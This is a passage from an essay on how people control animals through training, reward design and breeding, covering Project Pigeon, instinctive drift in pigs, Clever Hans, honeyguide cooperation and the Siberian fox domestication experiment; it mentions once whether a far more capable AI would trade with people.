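A pigeon might have to guide the missile for minutes, and stopping to eat grain would interrupt the guidance. The team therefore made rewards rarer and harder to predict, until a pigeon would keep pecking for minutes without any. NIST's *The Saga of the Bird-Brained Bombers* reports that the birds could eventually peck 10,000 times in 45 minutes, or nearly four times a second.

One pigeon held a simulated missile on a street intersection in an aerial photograph for five minutes, although a pause of a second or two would have lost the target. The engineers guarded against such pauses by giving three pigeons a screen each and steering by the majority. Skinner's team also worked out a version that punished the bird in the minority when the birds chose different ships, and that bird then switched to the majority's target.

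In early 1944 Skinner took a pigeon to Washington to convince a committee of leading scientists. The bird had been in its harness for 35 hours, and it kept pecking at the target even when the scientists opened its box and flooded the screen with light. The committee still turned the project down. Skinner was not a neutral judge of the birds, but other evidence supports his confidence in them. He kept 30 of them, and after six years without practice they struck the target immediately. When the US Navy revived the idea after the war, its simulator tests found that a single pigeon lost the target only occasionally. The U.S. Army dates the end of that programme to 1953, when electronic guidance had proved reliable.

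No pigeon ever steered a real missile, so nobody knows how well the birds would have coped with a real descent. But in the simulator, the trainers controlled the birds about as well as reward allows. They decided what a bird saw, when it ate and which parts of its body it could move, and they needed only one simple act from it. The bird did not have to know what a missile was or share the navy's aims.

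### Training outside the box

Training can also work on animals that are free to leave. In August 2005, Hurricane Katrina swept eight dolphins out of their tank at a marine park in Gulfport, Mississippi. Eveleth, in *Kelly, the Sassy Dolphin*, recounts how the park's trainers found them 12 days later, less than a kilometre from the ruins. The dolphins were too familiar with nets to be caught with them, so the trainers anchored floating mats in the sea, went out four times a day, and taught the dolphins to slide onto the mats on command. They recovered all eight in about a week, although three disappeared for several days.

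Those dolphins could have refused, and in that sense the trainers had very little power over them. But the dolphins had already learned to slide onto the deck at the park, and had depended on people for food. Living in the open sea may have been a worse alternative than it seems, since a dolphin that has eaten from buckets for years is probably not very good at catching fish.

Guide dogs have to be more reliable than the dolphins or the pigeons had to be. A guide dog has to stop at kerbs, ignore other dogs and food on the pavement, and refuse its handler's order to walk into the path of a car. The handler often can't see whether the dog is doing these things. Schools breed dogs for the work, raise the puppies in family homes and then train them for months.

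*Predicting guide dog career success using machine learning and large language models* (Solomon, Shamis and colleagues, 2026) covers 990 dogs entering formal training at the Israel Guide Dog Center. Only 314 of them, or 32%, became guide dogs or were good enough to breed from. Some of the other 676 went into different assistance work.

Other estimates are higher. *Genomic information increases prediction accuracy of behavior traits of Labrador Retrievers* (Riser, Russenberger and colleagues, 2026) puts the graduation rate for assistance dogs in general at about 60%. *Decoding the path to success* reports rates from 36 to 71% across organisations. It gives an overall rate of 47.5%, but its counts of 678 successes and 1,082 releases come to 38.5%. The organisations train dogs for different jobs, which probably explains some of the spread.

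Riser and colleagues report that behaviour is the reason for 65 to 77% of failures. Selective breeding has improved the dogs' physical health much more than their behaviour. Hip problems once disqualified about 30% of guide dogs, but breeding programmes had made that share negligible by around the end of the 1990s, according to *Preliminary Analysis of Collar Sensors for Guide Dog Training*.

Some dogs that qualify as guides don't stay with their handlers until retirement. *Many Pros and a Little Cons* describes a New Zealand study of 118 guide dogs in which handlers returned 36% before retirement age, though often because of illness or a change in the handler's own life.

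The schools therefore don't know how to make any given dog reliable. They train many dogs and keep those that turn out well. At the Israeli rate, they need about three candidates for each success. Riser and colleagues put the loss on each rejected dog at $12,000 or more, and the price of a placed dog at close to $50,000. This method is expensive, but the dogs it produces are reliable enough that thousands of blind people trust them with their lives.

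### Pigs that stopped paying in

Keller Breland, one of Skinner's assistants on Project Pigeon, went into business with his wife Marian, training animals for shows, shop displays and television commercials. Breland and Breland (1961), in *The Misbehavior of Organisms*, reported that they had conditioned more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. Their methods generally worked, but they had also seen a pattern of failures that their theory couldn't explain.

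In one display, a pig had to pick up large wooden coins, carry them several feet and put them in a piggy bank. It usually earned food after four or five coins. Pigs learned this quickly and did it eagerly at first. Then, over weeks or months, they began to drop the coins on the way, push them along the ground with their snouts, toss them in the air and drop them again. Eventually a pig took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet. When the Brelands made the pigs hungrier, the problem got worse. One pig became so slow that it didn't earn enough food in a day, although it could have eaten at once if it had carried the coins straight to the bank.

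The Brelands trained a raccoon to pick up a coin and drop it in a metal box, though it was somewhat reluctant to let go. When they required two coins, it spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box without releasing them. They also trained chickens to peck plastic capsules down a slide to customers, but about a fifth of the birds instead dragged capsules into the cage and hammered them on the floor.

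The Brelands recognised these acts as part of how each species naturally gets its food. Pigs root, raccoons rub and rinse crayfish, and chickens break open seed pods and kill insects. The Brelands called the shift from trained acts towards these natural ones instinctive drift. In later experiments with rats and ball bearings, Boakes and colleagues (1978) found evidence that an object that regularly comes before food becomes a signal for food, and that the animal begins to treat the object as if it were food. If that is right, the reward itself produced the misbehaviour. More training strengthened the link between coin and food, and more hunger strengthened the response to the coin.

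The Brelands' pigs seemed fully trained for weeks before they began to drift from what they had been taught. If the Brelands had stopped watching after the first month, they would have concluded that a pig could learn to keep banking coins indefinitely. They couldn't ask the pigs what the coins had come to mean to them, and the pigs' early behaviour gave no warning.

The Brelands were sometimes able to use the animals' habits instead of fighting them. They tried to teach chickens to stand still on a platform for 12 to 15 seconds, but more than half of the birds scratched at the floor while they waited. So the Brelands added a jukebox and exhibited a dancing chicken. The chicken only had to stay on the platform for 15 seconds to get its food, but it might make more than 10,000 unnecessary scratches in a working day of about three hours.

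### A dolphin paid by the piece

Trainers at the Gulfport marine park taught their dolphins to bring them litter that fell into the pool, and rewarded them with fish. Tim Hoffland, who directed the training, told Eveleth that a dolphin got the same amount of fish for a piece of litter of any size. Kelly, one of the dolphins the trainers later recovered from the sea, started keeping litter under a rock at the bottom of the pool and bringing it up in small pieces when a trainer was around. In some versions of the story, she tore the pieces off a larger sheet of paper. The staff noticed that she often went straight to the same place, but they found her store only when they drained the pool to replace some glass.

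The trainers wanted a clean pool, but they rewarded each delivery of litter. If each delivery earned one fish, a sheet of paper would earn one fish whole and ten fish if torn into ten pieces. It would also make sense to keep litter on the bottom of the pool for later. The people in Michigan who faked woodchuck scalps had exploited the same kind of gap between what was wanted and what was rewarded. An employer can at least explain to people what the payment is for and forbid the obvious tricks, though this doesn't always help.

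The story depends on the memories of people who liked Kelly and thought her exceptionally clever, and it doesn't show how the behaviour began. She may have worked out a scheme, or she may once have brought a fragment by chance, received a fish and repeated what worked. Kuczaj, Xitco and Gory (2010), in *Can Dolphins Plan their Behavior?*, warn that anecdotes can't separate planning from trial and error. They tested two other dolphins that had to drop four weights into a device to get a fish. The dolphins had only seen divers carry one weight at a time. When the weights were far enough away, both dolphins began to carry several on each trip, so dolphins can apparently find a more efficient way to earn a reward without anybody showing them.

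Whether Kelly planned the trick makes little difference to the trainer, because the rule for giving out fish rewarded it either way. A better rule might base the reward on the weight of the paper, so that tearing it up gained nothing, though Kelly could still have hoarded it. Giving all the dolphins fish whenever the pool was clean would remove the reason to hoard, but a dolphin might then never connect the fish with anything it had done.

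### The horse that watched its questioners

In Berlin in the early 1900s, a retired schoolteacher, Wilhelm von Osten, spent several years teaching his horse, Hans, arithmetic. He rewarded correct answers with food. Hans answered by tapping a hoof, and seemed able to add, work with fractions and tell the date. A commission that included a zoo director and a circus manager examined Hans in 1904 and found no trickery.

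The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether the questioner knew the answer. Hans was right roughly nine times in ten when the questioner knew it and less than once in ten when the questioner didn't. He also failed when he couldn't see the questioner. Pfungst eventually noticed that Hans began to tap when people leaned forward slightly to watch his hoof after asking a question. When the taps reached the right number, they relaxed and raised their heads a little, and he stopped. Pfungst could start and stop the tapping by making these movements deliberately, and he found it hard not to make them even after he knew about them.

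Von Osten thought he was rewarding arithmetic, but every time Hans earned food for a sum, he had also stopped tapping at a small movement of someone's head. Doing the sum and watching for the movement would have earned the same rewards, and watching was much easier for a horse to learn. Years of further practice under the same conditions would not have revealed the mistake. Someone had to set up a test in which the two methods would lead to different behaviour.

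Skinner described how to create a similar illusion on purpose. In a passage reprinted in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 46* (2024), he suggests rewarding a pigeon for pecking when it sees a card that reads PECK, and turning off the lights when it pecks at one that reads DON'T PECK. The pigeon soon obeys both cards and appears to read, but it couldn't follow a card with a new instruction.

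Professional trainers still have this problem. Lit and colleagues (2011) sent 18 handlers and their detection dogs through rooms that contained no drugs or explosives, after telling the handlers that scents might be present and that red paper would mark some of them. The teams reported 225 finds in 144 searches, and in rooms with red paper, the finds tended to be at the marked spots. The handlers decided what counted as an alert, so some of the mistakes may have been theirs rather than the dogs'. Either way, a handler who trusted his dog would have been relying partly on his own guess.

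### Reward delivered to the brain

Food is an inconvenient reward because it takes time to deliver and eat, and the animal eventually gets full. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to receive a weak electric current in certain parts of the brain. A trainer can deliver this current from a distance, at the exact moment the animal acts, and many times an hour. In the matching law's terms, the trainer can make R very large without waiting for the animal to get hungry.

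Talwar and colleagues (2002) used reward to steer five rats by radio. They put electrodes in the parts of the brain that receive signals from the left and right whiskers, and another in a bundle of nerve fibres that carries reward signals. An operator stimulated one side as a cue to turn, which probably felt to the rat like a touch on its whiskers. If the rat turned that way, it got a burst of rewarding stimulation. The rats also learned to run forward for more bursts. Operators guided them up ladders, along ledges, through pipes and across piles of rubble, from up to 500 metres away and for as long as an hour. They could also send the rats into bright open areas, which rats normally avoid.

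This is ordinary operant conditioning with a faster reward and a private signal. The rats had to learn what the cues meant and be physically able to do what the operator wanted. The method gave the operator a lot of control over what the rats did, but the demonstration didn't test what they would do once the signals stopped.

Most recent work on insects steers them by triggering movements instead of rewarding them. In 2025, researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology demonstrated a 74-milligram device that stimulates a bee's brain through three fine needles. They reported that the bees obeyed commands to turn about nine times in ten. The device needed a wired power supply because a battery would have been too heavy for a bee to carry. The same year, a team at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore demonstrated a machine that fits electronic backpacks to cockroaches in about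 a minute each. Four of the cockroaches covered about 80% of a test area with obstacles in ten and a half minutes.

Companies have made larger claims. In November 2025 the Moscow company Neiry announced flight tests of pigeons with brain implants and small solar-powered backpacks. It said an operator can steer the birds much like drones and that they need no training. It was still promoting them in 2026. The German company SWARM Biotactics says it is developing steerable cockroaches to carry sensors into places too dangerous for soldiers or rescuers.

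The pigeon claims are plausible, given what Talwar's team did with rats, but a film of a pigeon arriving where its operator wanted is poor evidence of control, because homing pigeons fly to their loft without any implant. In a convincing test, experimenters would choose each turn at random, switch the stimulator on for only half of the flights, and compare how often the bird turned the chosen way with the stimulator on and off.

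## Exchange with free animals, and what the lack of a language costs

The dolphins that came back to their trainers after Hurricane Katrina had been fed from buckets for years, but people also get help from wild animals that nobody has owned, penned or trained. According to *Safeguarding human–wildlife cooperation* (van der Wal, Spottiswoode and colleagues, 2022), in all known cases people and animals cooperate to get food, and only two kinds of cooperation survive. Honey hunters in Africa work with birds called honeyguides, and fishers in Brazil and Myanmar work with dolphins. Orcas, the same species as SeaWorld's Tilikum, herded whales towards human whalers in Australia for nearly 100 years, until European settlers forced the Indigenous people out of the area. Indigenous accounts from North America describe people and wolves hunting bison together.

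In each of these partnerships, the animal and the people can each do something the other finds hard. The animal also gets its share immediately, so it doesn't have to trust anyone.

### Honeyguides

The greater honeyguide is a small brown bird that eats beeswax. It knows where the bees' nests are, but bees can sting it to death. People can drive bees off with smoke and chop open a tree, but they have trouble finding the nests. A honeyguide looking for help makes a chattering call near a person, then flies from tree to tree until it reaches a nest. The person takes the honey and the bird eats the wax. A Portuguese missionary described the arrangement as early as 1588, according to the University of Cambridge's *How honeyguide birds talk to people* (2016).

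People signal to the birds too. Yao honey hunters in northern Mozambique make a loud trill followed by a grunt, "brrr-hm", which they learn from their fathers and other elders. Spottiswoode, Begg and Begg (2016), in *Reciprocal signaling in honeyguide-human mutualism*, tested whether the call does more than reveal that a person is nearby. According to Science News' *Humans, birds communicate to collaborate*, Spottiswoode walked with two Yao hunters on 72 searches of 15 minutes each, while a loudspeaker played a recording every seven seconds. The recording was of the traditional call, of a Yao man saying words such as his own name, or of a dove.

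A honeyguide joined about two-thirds of the searches with the traditional call, a third of those with dove sounds and a quarter of those with words. The chance of finding a nest was 54% with the traditional call and 17% with the control sounds. The samples were small, about 24 searches per sound if divided evenly, but the difference is large.

A honey hunter therefore has some influence over a wild bird, but he can't rely on it. No bird came in a third of the searches with the right call. Science News also reports that 24 of 97 hunts led by a bird ended without a nest. The call has only one message, roughly that somebody here is looking for honey. A hunter can't use it to ask for the nearest nest or to arrange a hunt for the next morning.

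### Local calls

Hadza hunters in northern Tanzania call honeyguides with a melodic whistle instead of the Yao trill and grunt. In *Culturally determined interspecies communication between humans and honeyguides*, Spottiswoode and Wood (2023) played both calls in both countries, along with recordings of men calling their own names. The table shows how often a honeyguide offered to guide the researchers.

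| Place | Hadza whistle | Yao trill and grunt | Man calling his name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanzania (30-minute searches) | 81.5% | 24% | 26.1% |
| Mozambique (15-minute searches) | 25.9% | 73.1% | 50% |

The birds responded most to whichever call the local people used. The researchers measured how quickly each sound faded with distance. Local calls did not carry better in their home landscape, so the birds have probably learned what the call means where they live. In Mozambique, a foreign honey-hunting call attracted fewer birds than a man calling his name, though that difference could be due to chance.

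Once a call is established, neither side gains by changing it. Hadza hunters find about 3.3 nests an hour with a honeyguide and 0.5 without one. From these rates, Spottiswoode and Wood calculate that a man in Hadza country who whistles for half an hour should find nests at a rate of 2.8 an hour, compared with 1.2 for a man who uses the Yao call. Nobody had to negotiate the whistle with the birds, because hunters who used the local call found more honey and birds that responded to it found more wax.

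Calls also vary over shorter distances. The University of Cape Town's *Study shows humans use local dialects to communicate with honeyguides* (2026) describes recordings of 131 hunters in 13 villages in one Mozambican reserve. The further apart two villages were, the more their calls differed, and differences in habitat did not explain this. Hunters who had moved seemed to use the calls of their new village. The researchers think the birds learn these dialects too, but they did not test this.

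### What the bird gets paid

Yao hunters leave wax for the honeyguide, sometimes on a bed of leaves. Wood, Pontzer and colleagues (2014), in *Mutualism and Manipulation in Hadza-Honeyguide Interactions*, found that Hadza men instead hid, buried and burned honeycomb to keep the bird hungry, so that it would guide them again. The researchers estimated that the Hadza got 8 to 10% of their diet with the birds' help.

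Here the human cognitive advantage affects the terms of the exchange. The hunters cut the honeyguide's share with the next hunt in mind, and the bird can't insist on a larger share before it sets off. It can still stop guiding. Young honeyguides try to guide people within weeks of leaving the nest, but Spottiswoode and Wood note that the habit can weaken or strengthen with experience. If people never left any wax, they would probably have fewer guides.

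Several African peoples believe that a honeyguide cheated of its wax takes revenge by leading the hunter to a dangerous animal. Lloyd‐Jones, Muamedi and Spottiswoode (2025), in *To Bees or Not to Bees*, looked for evidence of this in Mozambique. In 2018, birds led people to something other than bees in four of 108 cases, three times to a snake and once to a dead mammal. This was no more common after hunters had failed to provide wax, and the researchers think the birds probably misremembered where a nest was. Four cases are too few to rule out revenge. But the belief may help the birds even if it is false, because it gives hunters a reason to leave them wax.

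The exchange also depends on the wax reaching the bird that led the hunters to the nest. Lloyd Jones and colleagues (2022) set up cameras at harvested nests and recorded nine other species coming to eat the wax, as well as other honeyguides. The competition seems to favour the guide, which is already there when the hunters leave and can eat before the rest arrive.

### The net fishers of Laguna

In Laguna, in southern Brazil, fishers stand in shallow water with hand-thrown nets and wait for wild bottlenose dolphins to bring them mullet. *Synchronous human–dolphin foraging increases fishing success despite prey unpredictability* explains that a dolphin has difficulty picking out one fish from a large, fast-moving school, while a fisher can net many fish at once but can't see them in the murky water or follow them out of reach.

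Cantor, Farine and Daura-Jorge (2023), in *Foraging synchrony drives resilience in human–dolphin mutualism*, recorded the fishing with drones, sonar, underwater microphones and GPS wristbands. The dolphins herd the mullet towards the shore and then give a cue, most often a sudden deep dive. The fishers cast their nets about eight seconds later. Dolphins gave a cue in about two-thirds of the 2,805 recorded events, and the fishers responded correctly to roughly seven in ten of those cues. For the other cues, they threw too late or too far away, or didn't throw at all.

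Correct responses produced 86% of the mullet caught. The odds that a cast would catch anything were 17 times higher with dolphins present, but this estimate is very imprecise (95% confidence interval about 4 to 304). The dolphins' catch is harder to measure. After a well-timed cast, they made more of the rapid clicks dolphins use when closing in on prey, and sonar showed some taking fish from the nets. In interviews, 61% of experienced fishers said they had felt a dolphin pull out a fish or two.

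Dolphins that fish with people also have a survival rate about 13% higher than those that don't. They spend more time near the net-casters and less in parts of the lagoon where other fishers set illegal nets that drown dolphins. The researchers couldn't assign dolphins to fish with people, so the cooperative ones may differ in other ways that help them survive.

The dolphins decide where and when the humans throw their nets, even though the humans are more intelligent. The fishers' skill is partly in reading the dolphins, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Dolphins help fishermen in order to skim off the catch, study shows* reports that locals rate individual dolphins as "good", "bad" or "lazy". The fishers have no obvious way to improve a lazy one. The partnership works well for catching mullet, but it is weak evidence of human control because both sides already want the fish near the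 shore.

The fishing partnership is at least 140 years old, according to Scientific American's *A Famed Dolphin-Human Fishing Partnership Is in Danger of Disappearing*. The main threat is overfishing by other boats. With fewer mullet, fishers and dolphins have less reason to turn up, and the dolphins range further into the illegal nets. Cantor and colleagues' model predicts that if the mullet collapse, the partnership will die out in 40 to 60 years. In the model, it survives a collapse only if the authorities remove the illegal nets and somebody gives the fishers an incentive to keep taking part.

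Oceanbites' *A Story of Fishers and Dolphins in Southern Brazil* summarises interviews with 188 fishers between 2008 and 2024. At the sites open to outsiders, the fishers came to depend slightly less on the dolphins and learn less from their families, but most of these declines were too small to distinguish from chance. New partnerships can also start. National Geographic's *This Florida Angler Saw Dolphins as a Nuisance* (2026) describes a fishing guide on Florida's Crystal River who has spent about a decade building one with dolphins that flush fish out of oyster beds.

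The Laguna fishers and dolphins would both benefit if the fishers could tell the dolphins where the illegal nets are. Of 12 dead dolphins that washed up between 2016 and 2018, six were entangled in fishing gear. People have no way to give the dolphins information that could help prevent deaths like these, even though doing so wouldn't require outwitting the dolphins or overcoming their motives.

### Would it pay to hire ants?

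Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, argues that people don't trade with ants because we can't tell them what we want or that we would give something in return, and that the ants' weakness has little to do with it. The example often comes up in discussions of whether a far more capable AI would bother to trade with people. Ants could clean inside pipes, chase other insects off crops, carry glue into cracks, or simply leave our kitchens. We would gladly give them something in return, and we can't get much of this by force. We can kill ants or take their food, but we can't make an ant clean a pipe by beating it.

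Grace supports this with a rough estimate. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants eat 2 kilograms, which would cost about $3 in sugar. She raises the wage to $5 to draw them away from foraging. Colonies of meat ants, an Australian species, can strip a carcass in weeks. If a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot takes three weeks, a colony moves about 70 grams a day. Grace guesses that less than 50 grams of crumbs, about the weight of a bread roll, fall in a small cafeteria each day. So the ants could clean its floor for about $5 a day, while light cleaning by a person costs around $35 an hour.

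Grace's arithmetic is right, but she has probably underestimated the ants. A colony that eats 2 kilograms of food a day must already collect at least that much, which is 40 times the weight of the crumbs. She also assumes a colony of a million ants, while a meat-ant nest usually has tens or hundreds of thousands. At 2 milligrams per ant, the 50 grams of breadcrumbs would themselves feed 25,000 ants for a day, so the ants might clean the floor without being given any other food.

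Ants already clean up dropped food outdoors without people having to communicate with them. In 2015, Elsa Youngsteadt and colleagues put out weighed pieces of hot dog, crisps and biscuit in Manhattan parks and on the planted strips in the middle of avenues. They estimated that ants and other small creatures on the strips along two long streets could eat the equivalent of 60,000 hot dogs a year.

But using ants to clean a cafeteria would save little. At $35 an hour, $5 buys about eight and a half minutes of a cleaner's time, which may be enough to sweep a small floor. A $300 robot vacuum that lasts three years costs 27 cents a day. Unlike ants, neither would put customers off eating there. Grace thinks ants have a bigger advantage in places people can't reach, such as the inside of a pipe. That seems right, but she doesn't estimate what the work would be worth.

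The estimate supports Grace's point that the ants' wages are not the obstacle. She gives less attention to environment design, which requires neither force nor an agreement.

### Ants in orchards

A text that historians usually date to AD 304 describes people in southern China selling ants' nests in bags to protect orange trees. The ants were weaver ants, which build nests of leaves in the branches and hunt the insects there. Citrus growers hung the nests in their trees and later laid bamboo strips between the trees so that the ants could spread.

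Using weaver ants to control orchard pests still works. In a 2015 review, Joachim Offenberg described Australian trials in which cashew and mango growers who used the ants earned roughly 70% more than growers who sprayed chemicals. The ants get trees full of prey and the growers get fruit with fewer pests, without any agreement between them.

But the growers have to accept the ants' behaviour as it is. Weaver ants bite fruit pickers, and they protect some sap-sucking insects because they drink the sugary liquid these insects produce. A grower who could negotiate might offer the ants extra sugar to give up the sap-suckers and stay in their nests on picking days.

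### Would a signal be enough?

Grace herself suspects that even if people could tell ants what they wanted, this might not be enough for exchange, because an ant may lack the memory and stable identity to keep a commitment it made five minutes earlier.

Memory is probably the smaller problem. In 2022, Baptiste Piqueret and colleagues gave ants a few drops of sugar water next to the smell of laboratory-grown cancer cells. After three trials, the ants spent more time near that smell than near the smell of healthy cells. Detecting diseases by scent is one of the jobs on Grace's list. An ant that can learn this can take part in an exchange that rewards each act immediately, much as a honeyguide does.

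Grace's simplest proposal requires more. She imagines telling the ants that if they all leave the house, they will get a plate of honey in the garden and nobody will kill them. The householder needs the whole colony, including ants that have never tasted the honey, to keep staying away. No ant can promise this on behalf of the others, and a forager that finds sugar in the kitchen will lay a scent trail for the rest. The householder could put out better food in the garden every day, but that would be bait rather than a trade, and a well-fed colony may grow. The threat of insecticide is also hard to convey, because ants that learn about it by walking through it usually die.

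People can already send ants at least one clear signal. Chemists can manufacture part of the scent that Argentine ants use to mark their trails. In 2014, Dong-Hwan Choe and colleagues reported that adding it to an insecticide killed more ants, because the scent drew them onto the treated surface. Here people used the signal to make force more effective, not to trade. A shared signal makes both trade and deception possible, and an ant that can't remember who cheated it has little protection.

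Trade without promises can still be worth a lot, as the honeyguides show, but it works only when both sides gain each time, or often enough to keep coming back. If one side must give something up now for a benefit next month, the two sides need a way to state the terms, and the side that gives first needs some reason to believe that the other will keep to them.

### What machine learning has decoded

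Machine learning has made it much easier to find patterns in animal sounds. In 2016, Yosef Prat and colleagues trained a program on nearly 15,000 calls from captive Egyptian fruit bats. It identified which of four things the bats were squabbling about, such as food or a sleeping place, about 61% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In 2024, Pratyusha Sharma and colleagues analysed nearly 9,000 of the short click sequences that sperm whales exchange. They found that the whales combine rhythm, tempo and other features in many more ways than biologists had recognised, though nobody knows what the combinations mean.

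Michael Pardo and colleagues reported the same year that African elephants seem to address one another with something like names. Their program used the sound of a call to identify which elephant it was meant for, and was right in 27.5% of cases, compared with about 8% on meaningless data. They then played recorded calls to 17 wild elephants. The elephants approached the speaker faster and answered sooner when the call had been meant for them than when it had been meant for another elephant.

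That comes close to using a decoded call to get an animal to do something, but the researchers replayed whole recordings. They couldn't isolate the name within a call, so they couldn't compose a new call to an elephant of their choice. As of 2026, there seems to be no published case of people using a machine-learned translation to get an animal to do a job.

The best example of people using an animal's decoded communication to produce a behaviour they chose is much older. In the 1940s, the biologist Karl von Frisch worked out that a honeybee's waggle dance shows other bees the direction and distance of food. In 1992, Axel Michelsen and colleagues reported that a mechanical bee dancing in a dark hive could send real bees towards places the experimenters had chosen, though it recruited far fewer than a live dancer does. The experimenters could direct the bees because bees already use the dance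 to tell one another where to fly.

Better decoding won't remove this limit, because a program can recover only the messages that animals already exchange. If elephants never make one another conditional offers, a complete elephant dictionary would have no phrase for "stay out of the maize and we will leave you a sack at the gate". A farmer would have to teach the elephants what a conditional offer is, as well as a signal for making one.

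The Wild Dolphin Project, a research group in the Bahamas, is trying to teach dolphins new signals. Its divers carry an underwater computer that plays invented whistles, each standing for an object dolphins like to play with, such as a piece of seaweed. The divers pass the objects to one another while the whistles play, hoping a watching dolphin will copy a whistle to ask for the object. The group has not yet shown that dolphins reliably do this. Separately, in 2025 Google announced DolphinGemma, a model trained on the group's recordings that predicts which sound a dolphin is likely to make next.

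## Breeding animals that want something different

A breeder can change what an animal's descendants want, while trainers, fence builders and honey hunters have to work with what the animal already wants. If people breed only the calmest animals in each generation, and calmness is partly inherited, later generations will be calmer from birth. Their handlers will need less force and fewer rewards.

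Taming accustoms an individual animal to people but isn't inherited, so the calf of a tame working elephant is born no tamer than a wild one. Domestication is heritable change in a population that breeds under human influence over many generations. Dogs are domesticated, but each puppy still needs some taming. In 1961 Freedman, King and Elliot reported that puppies raised in a large field without human contact until they were 14 weeks old remained wary of people.

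Breeding takes generations, and it requires control over mating, because an animal that chooses its own mate may choose a wild one. The breeder also has to do something with all the animals he doesn't breed from.

### The breeder's equation

Geneticists predict the effect of one generation of selection with a short formula:

R = h² × S

The selection differential, S, is how far the chosen parents are above their generation's average. The heritability, h², is the share of the differences between animals that parents pass on to their young. The response, R, is how far the average moves in the next generation.

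*Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999) estimates that genes account for about 35% of the variation in how defensively farm foxes react to people. Suppose a breeder scores foxes for tameness, and the scores follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. He breeds the tamest 5% of males, which average about 70.6, with the tamest 20% of females, which average 64. The parents therefore average 67.3, which is 17.3 points above the whole group (S). Their offspring should keep 35% of that difference, or about 6.1 points (R), and so average 56.1. After four generations at this rate, the average fox would score 74, making it tamer than 99% of the foxes he started with.

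Progress usually slows eventually, because selection uses up the genetic differences it depends on. If the foxes differed only because of how people had raised them, heritability (h²) would be zero and selection would have no effect.

### The Siberian foxes

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began an experiment of this kind in Novosibirsk. He suspected that people had turned wolves into dogs mainly by selecting for friendliness. According to Lyudmila Trut, who continued the work after his death in 1985, Belyaev started with 30 male silver foxes, a dark variety of the red fox, and 100 vixens, mostly from a fur farm in Estonia. The team didn't train the foxes and kept their contact with people short, so that any change would come from their genes. In later years they bred from at most 4 or 5% of the males and about 20% of the females.

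Once a month, starting when the cubs were one month old, an experimenter offered each one food by hand while trying to stroke it. At seven or eight months, the team graded the foxes. Class III foxes fled or bit when handled, Class II foxes put up with handling, and Class I foxes wagged their tails and whined. In the sixth generation the team had to add a fourth class, the "domesticated elite", for foxes that whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters. These made up 18% of cubs by the tenth generation, 35% by the twentieth, and 70 to 80% of the herd by 1999, after 30 to 35 generations.

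Selection seems to have worked partly by making the foxes easier to tame. Ordinary farm cubs begin to show fear at six weeks, but the selected cubs didn't until nine weeks or later, so they had longer to get used to people. After 12 generations, the level of stress hormones in their blood had fallen to slightly more than half the level in a control group, and by about the thirtieth generation it had halved again.

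Several foxes escaped from the farm and stayed away for days, but all of them came back. This is some evidence that they were reliable without supervision, although Trut thinks they probably couldn't have survived in the wild.

The foxes became friendly without becoming obedient, a trait the breeders had not selected for. In Terra Daily's *Siberian scientists breeding foxes for pets eye human link* (2020), the owner of a pet fox from the experiment calls the fox "friendly and kind" but not very obedient. The fox jumps on tables, gets into the fridge, and steals and hides things.

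The experiment used 45,000 foxes in its first 40 years. The team covered most of its costs by selling the pelts of foxes it didn't breed from. When the team lost that income in the 1990s, it had to cut the herd from 700 to 100.

### How tame the founders were

Belyaev's foxes came from farmed stock, though people often tell this story as if he had started with wild animals. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traced them to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where breeding began in the late 1800s. Most foxes there wouldn't breed in captivity at first, and vixens often ate their young, so the farmers could only keep breeding the foxes that coped with captivity. A photograph from 1922 shows Leo Frank, a promoter of the industry, holding a fox in his arms. In 1928 he supplied 65 pairs to start fox farming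 in Russia. Lord and her colleagues conclude that friendliness already existed in the population and that Belyaev made it more common.

Anna Kukekova, a geneticist who studies the Russian foxes, replied in The New York Times' *Why Are These Foxes Tame?* (2019) that old photographs are not scientific evidence. She said Belyaev's foxes sought out people, and nobody had shown that the Canadian ones did. *Human Social Evolution* also notes that most of the founding foxes reacted to people with fear, aggression or both. Kukekova later worked on a genetic survey of ten captive populations, which found nothing distinctive about the origins of the Russian herd, according to the University of Illinois' *Genetic patterns of world's farmed, domesticated foxes revealed via historical deep-dive*. Halie Rando, who led the survey, concludes that other farm foxes may have the same capacity to become friendly.

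The criticism only slightly weakens the claim that selection changed what foxes want from people, and matters more for how quickly breeding works. Belyaev bred friendly foxes from farm foxes in about ten generations, but Canadian and Russian farmers had already spent more than 60 years breeding those farm foxes from wild ones.

The earlier stage, getting wild animals to breed in captivity, may be harder. Belyaev's institute also tried to domesticate wild-caught river otters. Trut reports that only eight of the 50 otters contributed young to the next generation, and Lord and colleagues say the institute gave up.

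### How horses became rideable

Ancient DNA shows what may be the same kind of selection in horses. In *Selection at the GSDMC locus in horses*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) tracked 266 genetic markers linked to known traits in DNA from horse remains of different ages. Two markers stood out, one near ZFPM1, a gene linked to behaviour, and one near GSDMC. Selection near ZFPM1 began around 5,000 years ago, according to a 2026 review, *Integrative Advances in Equine Genomics From Reference Assemblies to Evolutionary History*. Selection near GSDMC began about 4,750 years ago, and the favoured version was common by about 4,150 years ago. GSDMC is associated with the shape of a horse's trunk, and in mice it affects the spine, coordination and muscle strength.

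People therefore seem to have bred horses for temperament slightly before they bred them for build. That order makes sense, because a horse with a strong back is little use if it won't tolerate a rider.

The selection for build must have been intense. The 600 years between those dates are about 75 horse generations of eight years each. If the favoured version of GSDMC rose from 1% to 95% of gene copies in that time, and each copy gave the same advantage, a horse with two copies would have had to leave a little over 20% more foals than a horse with none. Riders could have caused this without planning it, if they kept breeding from the horses that carried them best.

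The evidence about temperament is less direct. Mice without a working ZFPM1 gene are anxious, but nobody can test the temperament of Bronze Age horses. An earlier study, *The origins and spread of domestic horses from the Western Eurasian steppes*, found that the selected stretch of DNA around ZFPM1 is about 16 million letters long, so breeders may have been favouring a different gene in it. The dates are also uncertain. *Horse genetics, archaeology, and the beginning of riding* points out that the method tends to date the start of selection too late, and argues that people were already riding before about 2700 BC.

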